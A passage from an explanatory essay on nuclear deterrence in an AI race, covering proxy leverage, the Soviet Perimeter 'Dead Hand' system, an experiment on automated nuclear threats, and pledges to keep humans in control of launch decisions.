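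A country with a large AI lead might gain more by not trying to disarm its rival. Goldstein and Salib think it could win proxy wars far from the rival's homeland, where nuclear threats are hard to believe. They expect that if China won the race to AGI, the United States could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world. The forum post describes a more gradual method, in which the leading state makes a series of small demands and uses deniable attacks to slow its rival's economy. This is dangerous because nobody can predict which small demand a leader will regard as a threat to his survival. Nuclear revolution theory is consistent with this kind of leverage, since it never implied that nuclear weapons protect everything a state cares about.

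### Could a weaker state let a machine retaliate?

A government that fears a disarming strike could also give up some control over its own weapons. The Soviet Union did this with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. If the system detected a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and couldn't reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer. Russia reportedly still has it. In 2022 North Korea announced that if an attack endangered its command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

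Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automation could also help a state make threats, because a leader might hesitate to carry out a suicidal threat but a computer would not. This is an extreme form of Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance," because the decision is almost entirely outside the threatener's control.

In an experiment, more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some participants, chosen at random, read that an automated system would fire if its sensors detected an intervention. The rest read that people controlled the launch.

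Automation made the public about 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the threat. It made members of parliament nine points more likely to support backing down, but on average they did not find the automated threat more believable, which is odd if credibility was the reason. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, and that the uncertainty itself frightened them. That is plausible, but they offer it as a possible explanation after seeing the result. The effects are also modest, and many respondents did not change their minds.

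The biggest problem with applying the result is that the researchers told respondents the system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its rival. It wouldn't hand over the source code, because that might reveal a weakness, and it would have good reason to claim to have a system even if it didn't. Leaders also dislike giving up control, so a rival might reasonably doubt that they had done so. Schwartz and Horowitz answer that partial belief may be enough, and that the claim would be easier to believe from an autocrat who distrusts his generals or a leader who is losing a war.

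The dangers to the state that automates are easier to demonstrate. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the software that caused fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and the trading programs that contributed to a sudden stock market collapse in 2010. An enemy could also hack the system, which is a particular worry for a state that has fallen behind in AI, because its rival is better at attacking the software its deterrent would depend on.

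A system like Perimeter protects against the loss of the leaders, but it can't fire missiles that the attack has already destroyed. To save the missiles, the machine would have to launch on warning, which brings back the danger of false alarms. If such a machine cut the rival's chance of a successful strike from 90 to 50 per cent, the rival's resolve in the earlier example would fall from 17 to 4 per cent, which removes most of its leverage. But if the machine had a 1 per cent chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of an accidental nuclear war would be nearly 10 per cent over a decade.

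Both theories therefore imply that automated retaliation could cancel much of an AI lead, but at a terrible risk. The threat over Estonia is different because Russia would be using automation to take something. The threat's success wouldn't depend on which side had the better arsenal, and a state with fewer weapons could try it.

In Lima in 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, although no official talks on the subject followed. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions that use AI. The Modern War Institute essay describes Russia's position on human control as more ambiguous. Kimball calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient,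 because governments have agreed no definitions and no way to hold each other to it. A rival would have little reason to feel safer if the person in the loop had only 90 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.
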